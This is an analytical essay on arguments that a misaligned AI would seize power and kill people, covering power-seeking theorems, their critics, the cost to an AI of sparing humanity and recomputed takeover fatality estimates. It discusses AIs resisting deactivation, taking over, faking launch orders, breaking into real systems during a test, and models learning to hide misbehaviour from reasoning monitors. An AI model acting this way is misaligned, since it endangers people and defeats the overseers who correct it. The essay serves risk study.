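Suppose an AI can either shut down or stay on and calculate pi, make paperclips or tend a garden. Its goal gives each of these four endings a value, say 10 for shutting down, 6 for pi, 3 for paperclips and 0 for the garden. This AI shuts down, because that ending has the highest value. The same four values can be assigned to the endings in 24 ways. Shutting down gets the 10 in 6 of them and one of the activities gets it in the other 18, so the AI stays on under three quarters of these goals. The share is the same for any four different values. If staying on led to 99 activities instead of three, the share would be 99%.

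Turner and colleagues prove a more general version. They represent an environment as a set of states with moves between them, and a goal as a reward for each state. They then take any goal and consider the different ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. Roughly, if the futures open after one choice include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, the choice with more futures is better under at least as many shuffles as it is worse.

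They define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and V* is the total reward it would get from the best available plan. R(s) is the reward for being in that state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible goals. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, because it leads to one ending worth 1/2 on average. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three endings.

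The same reasoning applies to the video game *Pac-Man*. If the player walks into a ghost, the game reaches a "game over" state and stays there, while a living player can reach thousands of other lasting patterns of play. Staying alive is therefore better for most goals, including goals unrelated to the usual score. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent that maximised its average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it, if it physically could.

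"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" lists several limits on its results. The theorems cover perfectly optimal agents in finite environments, and real systems are rarely optimal. Some of the results also require symmetries that few environments have. Most importantly for human needs, the step from staying switched on to accumulating resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. An AI that stays on to water a garden is seeking power in the paper's technical sense, but it deprives nobody of food.

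### Objections to counting goals

Shuffling counts every version of a goal equally, but developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad argues that the shuffles are weak evidence of what a particular machine will do, because it acts on the values it has. He also shows that the result depends on how someone draws the tree. One could replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the AI can never leave and in which it harmlessly counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. In the small tree, replacing "off" with ten ways of counting sheep would cut the share of goals that favour the three activities from 75% to 3 in 13, or about 23%.

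Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. They can accept that most AIs would enter Dreamland, which would mean developers could remove the danger by telling AIs about it. Or they can say that a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being off, in which case counting endings was never a good guide to behaviour. A defender might reply that an AI's goals will probably concern the outside world, which it can't affect while counting sheep. That seems right, but it requires knowing something about the AI's goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed not to require such knowledge.

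Gallow studies the same question with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In any one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Gallow finds biases only when she has more than two options or makes several choices in a row. She then leans towards acts that leave less to chance, keeping her present desires, and choices that allow more choices later.

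The decision tree supports a lean towards options that lead to more choices, but this isn't the same as wanting to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, if her desires are random, they are more likely to favour roulette, because it can lead to many more choices. It is also unclear whether killing everyone would leave Sia with more choices, since other agents tend to force her to make decisions.

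Gallow adds that Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either. Someone who has to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. Gallow finds the tendency to keep one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but it is also in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being good at choosing means to ends does not require an agent to preserve its ends.

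Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an act promotes a goal only by comparison with some other act. In Sharadin's example, an academic named Artie wants tenure. Artie's chance of getting it is 95% with regular publications, 75% with occasional ones and close to zero with none. Because Artie will probably publish regularly, the overall chance is already about 91%. Publishing occasionally would lower Artie's chance compared with that 91%, but raise it compared with publishing nothing. The claim that seizing vast resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until someone names the alternative.

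Sharadin concludes that neither of the main theories of promotion supports Bostrom's argument. This may be too strong. The pi machine can compare its plans one at a time, and if seizing a continent would produce more digits than any less drastic plan, the comparison favours seizing it. But Sharadin is right that this result should not be assumed. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a pint of milk quickly, to adapt one of Gallow's examples, would take longer if it seized territory first.

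A simpler and perhaps more damaging objection is that power can be useful to most agents without most of them pursuing it, let alone pursuing it so far that humanity loses all power for good. The argument for extinction depends on most agents going that far, but its defenders mostly argue that power is useful. Money would help almost everyone get what they want, but Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Svarc compares the AI to a father who needs some money and influence to care for his children but does not always want more. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose pessimistic paper Svarc was criticising, replied that they were sympathetic to the point and that AIs might not want power strongly enough to seek extinction.

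Grace doubts that AI systems would pursue any goal so relentlessly. A thermostat has a goal of sorts, and a more capable one might also open and close the windows. A thermostat would have to be extremely goal-directed to build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Companies have reasons to stop well short of that, because a system that takes drastic and unexpected steps is a bad product. Grace also notes that taking over the universe makes sense only for an agent that cares about the distant future. Someone playing a timed game of chess, for example, shouldn't pause to train as a better player.

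In 2022, Grace could imagine that buyers would mostly want systems like the early GPT models and the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. But companies now compete to sell agents that carry out long projects by themselves. Her point about time horizons is still good, because even a project that lasts for months gives an agent no obvious reason to colonise space.

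None of these objections rules out the danger from a machine whose only goal is open-ended and long-term. A machine built only to compute digits of pi, for example, could compute more of them with more computers, which is clear without any theorem about random goals. The critics do show that such a machine is a special case. The premise is much easier to defend if it covers only goals that are open-ended, long-term and unchecked by any others.

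### Why people would be in the way

Andrew Critch and David Krueger set out the idea of human fragility in their 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). They call an AI system prepotent if it would transform the world and people could not stop it. They argue that humans could not survive in most of the states the Earth might end up in, so a prepotent system that nobody had tried to make safe would probably make the Earth unlivable for them. People and their crops need breathable air, fresh water and moderate temperatures, most of which machines can do without.

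The argument uses "most" here in the same way as the decision tree. Nearly every possible mixture of gases would suffocate people, but an AI would start with the present atmosphere, not one chosen at random, and would change it only if its actions affected the air. The fragility of the conditions for life is therefore dangerous mainly if an AI undertakes very large projects, which are hard to carry out without changing the air, water or temperature.

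Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, describes two ways an indifferent AI could destroy the conditions of life. First, it could burn living things as fuel, since they store energy. Many people object that the AI would have no reason to do this when there is vastly more energy elsewhere. Soares answers that it can take both, and that the biosphere is worth burning if it holds more energy than collecting it would use. Second, the AI could pursue the larger supply by enclosing the sun to capture its light or tearing it apart, and everything on Earth would freeze.

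Burning the biosphere for energy looks like the weaker of these threats. Soares recalls, from a calculation not redone for years, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight does in a day. If so, burning all life on Earth would provide a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight. Soares replies that any head start would let an AI reach galaxies that would otherwise drift out of range. But this would lead an AI to burn the biosphere only if it cared about that head start and had no reason at all to leave living things alone. Losing the sun is different, because people would die even if the AI never touched the Earth.

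In a reply to the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano finds a less exotic route more plausible, in which an AI economy growing as fast as possible wrecks the human habitat with its by-products, much as industry already pollutes the air. He thinks avoiding this would take only a minuscule share of the AI's resources. But an AI that gave human lives no weight would have no reason to use even that much.

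### Whether the AI could take what it wanted

Grace argues that intelligence alone brings less power than people assume. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat smarter than one person would therefore be unlikely to outdo a whole society. It would also have to compete with people who have AI tools of their own, and its earnings would probably go to its owners.

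This is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could suddenly seize the world, but it is less reassuring about a large population of systems far better than people at nearly everything. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing what society knows and at coordinating with one another. They might also gain power gradually, and people who depend on the same land and energy would end up no safer.

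Soares argues that an AI would have a motive to act against people early, because a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. Killing everyone might be easier than watching them indefinitely. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could remove this danger while giving up almost nothing. He worries more about weaker systems that kill people to win, and about AIs at war with one another, where a few days' advantage could decide who gets most of the resources. In either case, an AI with some concern for people might still sacrifice them, so these deaths wouldn't require indifference.

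### The limit of Soares's argument

After critics complained that the post ignored AIs that might care slightly, Soares added an introduction saying that the post only explains why an AI "truly indifferent" to humanity would destroy it. In the post's own example, the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and those that remain are there because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having people around would keep them too. Soares believes that getting an AI to care even a tiny amount is almost as hard as solving alignment completely, but he does not try to show this in the post.

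Christiano considers this the crux. If sparing people takes almost no resources, even a tiny preference for or against them will outweigh the value of their atoms. He expects AI systems to have messy preferences, and knows of no convincing account of an AI mind that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care about people at all. But an AI might also dislike people, or want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, but thinks incidental killing by a wholly indifferent AI is less likely than the other routes he lists.

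Strict indifference is a strong assumption. It requires an AI to give human needs exactly zero weight, and an AI that learned about the world from humans might give them some.

### Whether models trained on human writing are indifferent

*Human Values Are Contingent*, from If Anyone Builds It, offers a reason to expect AIs to be indifferent. On this account, human ancestors needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was for each to use its own brain as a model of everyone else's. Simulating other people's feelings made them feel some of the same things, which is why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. An AI has no human body and does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn from scratch that a stubbed toe hurts, and it can know this without caring about the pain.

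If this is right, AI will not acquire empathy the way people did. It might still acquire some concern for people, since developers deliberately train models to behave considerately. The page compares human feelings to the blood in an arm, which a robot arm does not need. But a robot arm can still lift things, and by the same reasoning a machine might treat people decently without having those feelings.

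Thorstad tried Russell's cancer story on GPT-4o, a model he calls far from the best. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused, explaining that the purpose of a cure was to save lives and end suffering. The exchange shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, which a crude reward maximiser would not. But it is weak evidence that the model cares, because the model gives up nothing by refusing in a conversation, and a system that was only pretending to care would give the same answer.

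A model's behavior during a task would be more informative, but it could still be hard to interpret. Suppose a model taking a security test is told it is in a simulation, but somebody has connected it to the internet by mistake. To finish the task, it breaks into a real company's computers.

This would resemble what the indifference argument describes, on a small scale, since the model would be putting outsiders at risk for a goal that had nothing to do with them. But it would fall well short of showing that the model didn't care about those outsiders at all. If the model really believed it was in a simulation, it would have thought there was nobody to harm. Its mistake would be partly factual, though a model that cared a great deal about bystanders would presumably take more trouble to check. The break-in also wouldn't show that the model was gathering resources for some distant purpose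 of its own, since it might only be trying too hard to finish an assignment.

A better test would give a model unmistakable proof that the bystanders were real and make it fail the task if it spared them. If the model stopped, it would have given them some weight, at least in that setting. Carrying on would be much stronger evidence of indifference than the accidental break-in. Neither result would transfer directly to a superintelligence, which might be trained very differently and would have far more options. It might also know that nobody could stop or correct it, and a test can't safely reproduce that.

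## Estimating what it would cost an AI to keep people alive

An AI that gave human lives a little weight might still let people die if saving them took too many resources. How much weight would be enough therefore depends on the resources needed, which depend on what the AI would have to preserve, because human bodies use far less energy than the planet that feeds them.

### Bodies, shelters and a living planet

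A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use 800 billion watts, or 800 gigawatts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the Sun's output that human bodies use:

(8 × 10¹¹) / (3.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

Eight hundred gigawatts is about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same figure in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, and accept that this much power would be trivial for anything able to harvest stars.

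But people need those 100 watts as food, and nearly all food depends on plants that grow in sunlight. Sunlight also drives the rain and keeps the oceans from freezing. To survive, the biosphere needs roughly the sunlight the Earth gets now, which is about 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. This is more than 200,000 times the power that human bodies use, and it is what an AI would give up by leaving the Earth alone.

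Keeping people alive in shelters would take much less energy, though everything living outside could die. Suppose an AI moved everyone into sealed buildings and grew crops under lamps, and 1% of the electricity ended up as food. Feeding everyone would then take 80 trillion watts. In a podcast conversation about an economy run by AI, Wiblin and Shulman put humanity's present energy use at about 10 trillion watts. Adding that amount for everything else brings the total to about 90 trillion watts, which is about 1 part in 4 trillion of the Sun's output and roughly 2,000 times less than the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

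An AI might need even fewer resources to keep people alive as uploads, meaning people whose brains have been scanned in detail and now run as computer programs. A brain uses about 20 watts, so computers as efficient as brains could run 8 billion uploads on 160 gigawatts. Many people would regard uploading as death followed by the creation of a copy.

Leaving the Earth its sunlight would also be harder than it sounds if an AI built a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that collectors inside the Earth's orbit would have to orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap between them would not naturally stay in line with it. The collectors would also give off heat, which could overheat the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

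*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates the temperatures for a sphere of silicon solar cells. Only a sphere outside the Earth's orbit could keep the cells cool enough to work and let life on Earth continue. Even then, a complete sphere would warm the Earth by 140 degrees Celsius, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters's compromise is a partial sphere a little over twice as far from the Sun as the Earth, which would warm the planet by less than 3 degrees but collect only 4% of the Sun's power.

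An AI that settled for this design would give up 96% of the Sun's energy, far more than the 1 part in 2.2 billion that falls on the Earth. Some of that loss comes from the limited supply of silicon in the solar system, and a superintelligence might find a better design. Still, the sunlight that falls on the Earth is the minimum an AI would give up by preserving the planet, and an AI that wanted all the Sun's energy could have to give up far more.

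### The price of a delay

An AI that planned to spread beyond the solar system could leave humanity the whole Sun and lose very little. Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that nothing leaving the Earth now could ever reach galaxies more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the space in between is expanding too fast. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, and they contain at least 10²¹ stars.

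An AI would lose more from delay. The distance it could reach, about 16.5 billion light years, shrinks by about one light year every year, and about three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable. Because the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the share lost each year is about three times 1 in 16.5 billion, or 1 in 5.5 billion. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion and argues that humanity has no need to rush into space. At that rate, a month's delay would lose about 1 part in 60 billion.

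An AI would start on Earth, where the quickest way to build up its industry might be to boil the oceans for cooling and turn the ground into machinery. Sparing people would slow it down. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that killing everyone would gain the AI between 1 in a billion and 1 in a trillion of its resources. At Ord's rate, 1 in a billion corresponds to a delay of about five years, and 1 in a trillion to about two days.

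Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then hold back its most destructive work while it moved people in. Preserving the Earth would take longer, though Greenblatt expects less than three years. Even a three-year delay would mean a loss of only about 1 part in 1.7 billion. These are guesses about a kind of industry nobody has seen, but they would have to be too low by a very large factor for the loss to be substantial to a patient AI.

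Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people collectively spend far more than that on minor concerns, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

### Why cheap things still go undone

Even if keeping people alive took few of an AI's resources, the AI would still need a reason to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that keeping a pile of forty-one stones at home would take almost no effort, yet hardly anyone does it. Few people put out sugar for the nearest anthill, either. An AI would spend 800 gigawatts on people only if it preferred that to every other use of the power.

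Yudkowsky used money to make the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The Earth's share of the Sun's light is like $77 out of the $170 billion that the French businessman Bernard Arnault was worth, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Commenters replied that Arnault has given tens of millions to charity, so it would have been right to expect him to spare something for the less fortunate. Others objected that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift.

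Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point that the size of the solar system doesn't by itself give an AI a motive to keep people alive. But the example of the stones is a poor guide to whether an AI would have that motive. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing in which it matters whether people live or die, and there is no comparable body of writing about the importance of keeping forty-one stones.

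Christiano thinks training could easily give AI systems the tiny amount of care needed to keep people alive. Humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind, and he estimates they would still spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. AI systems learn by imitating people, and their developers reward them for treating people well. He sees little in training that would remove kindness too slight to affect performance.

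In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will adopt preferences just because they read about them. They suspect that doing so is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure. They also expect that any preference an AI did adopt this way would get mixed up with its other preferences. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to change them first.

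Humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, so their kindness can't support much confidence that an AI would be kind. But it makes it hard to justify near-certainty that an AI would give people less than a billionth of its concern.

Even a small fraction of an AI's resources can outweigh the value it places on people. A month's delay would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, or some 12 billion stars by Ord's figures. An AI that valued humanity as much as a thousand stars would care about people in a sense, but would still let them die to avoid the delay. One critic of Greenblatt's notes compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples.

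Greenblatt replied that by a small motivation he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large that amount is. He thinks this is a natural way to care, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. That seems true of people, but whether it would be true of an AI depends on whether the AI thinks about killing as people do or simply adds up the value of different futures. We can't determine that by calculating how much it would have to give up.

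### Recomputing Greenblatt's estimate

In his notes, Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over, meaning they hold effectively all power against people's wishes. He considers three ways people might then die.

In the first, industrial expansion destroys the conditions people need to live. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation is not enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a 68% chance that people are spared, which he rounds to 70%. He also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motivation, above one part in a thousand, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the chance that people are spared to 72%. After allowing for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that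 it kills everyone.

The second possibility is that AIs want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, which adds a 4% chance of extinction. The third is violence during the takeover. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction and expects about 50% of people to die on average.

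The table shows these totals recomputed with different inputs. The calculations treat the three causes as independent, keep Greenblatt's proportions for how many people die when care fails, and assume that active hostility kills 6% of people on average.

| Inputs | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own | 22% | 50% |
| Chance of a small motivation is 50%, not 85% | 37% | 65% |
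| Chance of a small motivation is 15%, not 85% | 52% | 80% |
| A small motivation fails 40% of the time, not 15% | 33% | 61% |
| A small motivation is certain and always prevents industrial disaster | 9% | 36% |
| The takeover itself kills nobody | 18% | 33% |

A change of ten percentage points in either the chance that the AIs care a little or the chance that a little care fails has the same effect on the estimated risk of extinction. The first chance matters more in practice because people disagree about it so much. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes put it no higher than 10% to 15%, which more than doubles the estimated risk.

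Greenblatt's 85% also relies heavily on the possibility that an AI would keep people alive as part of a bargain rather than out of kindness. It might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for leaving people unharmed, or hope to strike a more exotic bargain with distant civilisations it could never meet. In later discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that kindness alone would be enough at roughly 50%. For anyone who gives no weight to these bargains, the second row of the table is the relevant one, and it still makes survival more likely than extinction.

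Violence during the takeover affects the number of deaths about as much as everything to do with industry. Even if every AI cared enough to prevent an industrial disaster, more than a third of people would die on average.

### When a little care is not enough

The low cost of delay assumes an AI that values resources in the distant future as much as resources now. Suppose instead that it discounts the future at 10% a year, so that something worth 110 next year is worth 100 today. Waiting a month then costs it:

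1 − 1.1^(−1/12) ≈ 0.8%

That is just under 1% of everything it hopes to achieve, and nearly 500 million times what a patient AI would give up for the same month. Even one of Greenblatt's more strongly motivated AIs, willing to give up one part in a thousand, might refuse. An AI willing to give up one part in a million would accept only if its discount rate were below about 0.0012% a year, which is far lower than people's usually are.

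Greenblatt answers that impatience also makes a takeover less likely. If an AI discounts the future so steeply that a takeover would lose most of its value before it was complete, the AI has less reason to attempt one and more reason to accept a deal with humans. This argument helps if the AI is extremely impatient, but an AI that discounted the future at 10% a year and could take over within a year or two would still have plenty to gain.

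Competition could have the same effect on AIs that were perfectly patient. Suppose several AIs are racing to expand, and each one's industrial capacity doubles every year. An AI that stops for a month to protect people will be behind its rivals by:

1 − 2^(−1/12) ≈ 5.6%

An AI that waits while the others don't will stay about 6% behind them if they all grow at the same rate afterward. The AIs would lose almost nothing if they all waited, but any one that waited alone would lose a lot. If they couldn't agree to wait together, they might all go ahead without waiting, even if each cared slightly about people.

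A doubling time of a year is speculative. *The industrial explosion*, a post about how fast an automated economy could grow, argues that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology if AI did all the thinking. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, production across all types of robot now doubles about every three years on average. At that rate, a month's pause would leave an AI about 2% behind. Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, though from a very small base, which would make the gap about 11%. At any of these rates, the gap is far larger than 1 part in 60 billion.

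Neglect here hardly depends on anyone's values, because making every AI in the race slightly kinder would change nothing. An AI that cared enough would accept being 6% behind, but it might then lose influence to less scrupulous rivals.

Greenblatt also acknowledges that AIs might slightly prefer to save people but never get round to it. Human organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, partly because somebody has to organise the effort. He thinks an AI already managing a vast industrial expansion is unlikely to have this problem.

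### Deaths during a takeover

A small motivation to spare people would do even less to restrain an AI that was still fighting for power. If killing a billion people raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up the equivalent of 1% of everything it hoped to gain. This is why Christiano worries more about weaker systems than about an AI in full control. An AI in full control could guard people with few resources, since four AI guards per person, each using as much power as a human brain, would need less energy than the person does.

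Greenblatt thinks the deaths could range from almost nobody to the majority of humanity. He found it moderately persuasive that human coups usually kill a small share of a country's population. Killing fewer people might also help an AI keep human allies while it still needed them. Critics replied that coup leaders want a living population to rule, and an AI with enough robots would not. One critic worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking launch orders. Greenblatt guesses that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, but an AI could follow it with something else.

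In 2026 Levin argued that AI is much more likely than Greenblatt thinks to kill either nearly everyone or almost no one. Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1% of people, and an 8% chance of anything in between. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If AI does take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

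Levin's main reason for doubting that industry would kill billions and spare the rest is that people would fight back. If the oceans began to boil, humans would resist desperately, and they would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. The intermediate outcome would also require an AI that cared enough to take power without killing everybody, but too little to prevent billions of deaths afterwards. Levin also argues that societies hold up under strain until their hospitals, power grids and armies fail, after which deaths rise suddenly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

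The point about resistance is good, and it suggests Greenblatt may treat industry and conflict as more separate than they would be. The comparison with airliners is weaker because an AI, unlike a falling plane, could choose how many people to save. It could build shelters for a tenth of humanity and stop there. A race could also produce the combination Levin finds unlikely, if an AI took power without much bloodshed and then faced a rival that left it no time to be careful. Levin adds that a rogue AI might behave irrationally, which makes any estimate that assumes careful weighing of tradeoffs less reliable.

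### Alive but dependent

All of these estimates cover only survival. People in a well-run shelter would have subsistence but not security because, as Greenblatt says, survivors would still have lost their power.

It is also uncertain what keeping people alive would mean for them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, and another that lets people develop but steers them towards its own strange preferences. In a third case, the AI turns everyone into uploads and leaves them alone, and whoever first learns to control the simulation rules the others until the stars die out. Nobody starves in any of these futures, and all of them would count as successes if judged only by the number of survivors.

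An AI could spare the energy for something better. Greenblatt notes that a patient AI would lose far less by giving humanity a whole star than by the initial delay. But dependable protection would require the AI to bind itself in a way it couldn't later undo, or to leave people with enough power to hold it to its promises. An AI that had just taken that power away might be much less willing to do either than to give up energy.

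## Testing the argument that selection would override any values built in

An AI that wanted to keep people alive would have no reason to rush its industry at their expense. But according to the substrate-needs convergence argument, summarised by Petillo in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, such an AI would still end up destroying them. The researcher Forrest Landry developed the argument, and Remmelt Ellen has explained it to AI safety researchers. A substrate is what a thing is made of, mostly silicon and metal for computers and carbon compounds for living things.

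### The nine steps

1. No system can fully sense, predict or control the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that even a superintelligence can't foresee.
3. Some of its parts will eventually promote their own growth more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals takes more control than any system could have.
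6. Parts that serve their own growth therefore gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore keeps expanding until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever values it began with.

Steps 1 and 2 are easy to accept, since sensors are noisy and every model of the world leaves something out. Step 3 covers many kinds of change. A cosmic ray might flip a bit, a program might learn something new, or a factory might connect two working parts in an unfamiliar way. Step 4 requires only that some of these changes make the parts that have them more common. No part has to want anything for either step to hold. For example, if a scheduling program happens to order spares for its own servers slightly early, those servers break down less often, and after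 some years more of the system runs on copies of that program.

Petillo's comparison with cancer leaves open whether an AI would suppress growth-seeking parts better than an immune system suppresses tumours. An AI is more intelligent, but a growth-seeking part might make the whole AI hardier, which a tumour never does for a patient. The AI would then have less reason to remove it.

Step 7 is weaker than it looks. Computers can run in the same rooms as people, and a machine that tolerates extreme heat doesn't necessarily need it. The conflict comes mainly from mining and manufacturing, which an AI could in principle move off the Earth. A reader of Ellen's *The Control Problem* pointed out that machines could also use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that the machines' plans don't matter, because the argument is about effects nobody tracks. But untracked effects would make the Earth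 uninhabitable only if they grew very large and nothing corrected them, which step 5 is supposed to establish.

Steps 8 and 9 also depend on step 5. Faster and tougher machines could still protect people if they kept their original goals. Petillo adds that humans have a reason to restrain their industry, because they would die without a living environment, and that an AI has no such reason built in. An AI's physical needs would not give it that reason, but an aligned AI's values would, for as long as it kept them.

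### Why step 5 carries the weight

A small model shows what step 5 has to prove. Suppose new growth-seeking variants arise at a rate of *m* a day. Each existing variant makes copies of itself at a rate *r*, and the AI finds and removes variants at a rate *c*. The number of variants, *n*, then changes at this rate:

dn/dt = m + (r − c) × n

If the removal rate *c* is greater than the copying rate *r*, the number of variants settles at m/(c − r). With 10 new variants a day, a daily copying rate of 5% and a daily removal rate of 25%, there are never more than about 50 at a time. If the removal rate falls to 6%, the number settles at 1,000. At 4%, removal is slower than copying, so the number keeps growing and reaches about 37,000 after one year and 1.5 million after two.

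The first four steps show at most that *m* and *r* are greater than zero. An AI could make mistakes every day forever and still keep the number of variants small. The argument establishes extinction only if it also proves that no AI could keep *c* above *r*.

Defenders can reply that the AI has to remove every kind of variant faster than that kind spreads. It can't remove a kind it can't detect, and removing the others leaves that kind more room. There is some evidence of this effect in training. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

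But a variant can't stay hidden while it changes the atmosphere. To threaten people's subsistence, it would have to take over factories or release a great deal of something poisonous, and an AI monitoring the air would notice. The danger is that it might notice late. Leaded petrol poisoned people for decades before governments banned it, partly because so much already depended on it. An AI could be just as slow to act, though governments did eventually correct the mistake.

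### What error correction can protect

Digital systems have a defence that living things mostly lack, which is that they can compare exact copies. Suppose an AI stores its goals in three places and, whenever the copies disagree about a bit, goes with the majority. If each copy has a probability *p* of getting that bit wrong on a given day, the vote fails only when at least two are wrong:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

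If *p* is one in a million, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. A single copy of a trillion-bit file would pick up about a million errors a day, while the vote would let through about three. With five copies, an error would get through about once every 270 years, and with seven, about once every 78 million years. These figures assume that the AI repairs damaged copies daily and that the copies fail independently.

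Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* reports that cells initially miscopy about one DNA letter in 100,000. Proofreading and repair reduce the final rate in animals, plants and fungi to about one in 10 billion or fewer per generation. Evolution by natural selection needs some inherited errors, and an AI could make errors in its stored goals much rarer than they are in any animal's DNA.

Ellen accepts that error correction works very reliably on bits, and that backups work well in aircraft, where the software isn't constantly changing, but doubts that the same methods would work on a large neural network that keeps learning, or on an entire automated economy. This objection is fair, because if all three copies learn the same wrong lesson, their outputs will match and the vote won't catch the error. Voting can preserve a written goal such as "keep the air breathable", but it can't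 check whether the AI's factories are doing so.

An AI could check that separately by measuring the air and testing each new part before installing it. A defender of the argument replied that such checks fail wherever nobody thought to look, and gave the example of the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight. Boeing was presumably under more scrutiny after two earlier fatal crashes, but workers still left out some bolts and inspectors didn't notice.

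The example shows that control is imperfect, as already stated in steps 1 and 2, but not that errors accumulate until control collapses. The plane landed, investigators found the cause, and airlines checked their other aircraft. In the model's terms, *m* was above zero, but *c* was still larger than *r*.

Petillo offers a more general reason to expect errors to grow. A gas in a closed container is predictable because the movements of its atoms average out, but the paths of three bodies orbiting one another are not, because small errors in a forecast grow. If the world is more like the three bodies, no simulation will stay accurate for long. However, a system can be impossible to predict far ahead and still be easy to steer. The James Webb Space Telescope is in an orbit where small deviations grow, and engineers keep it there by firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks.

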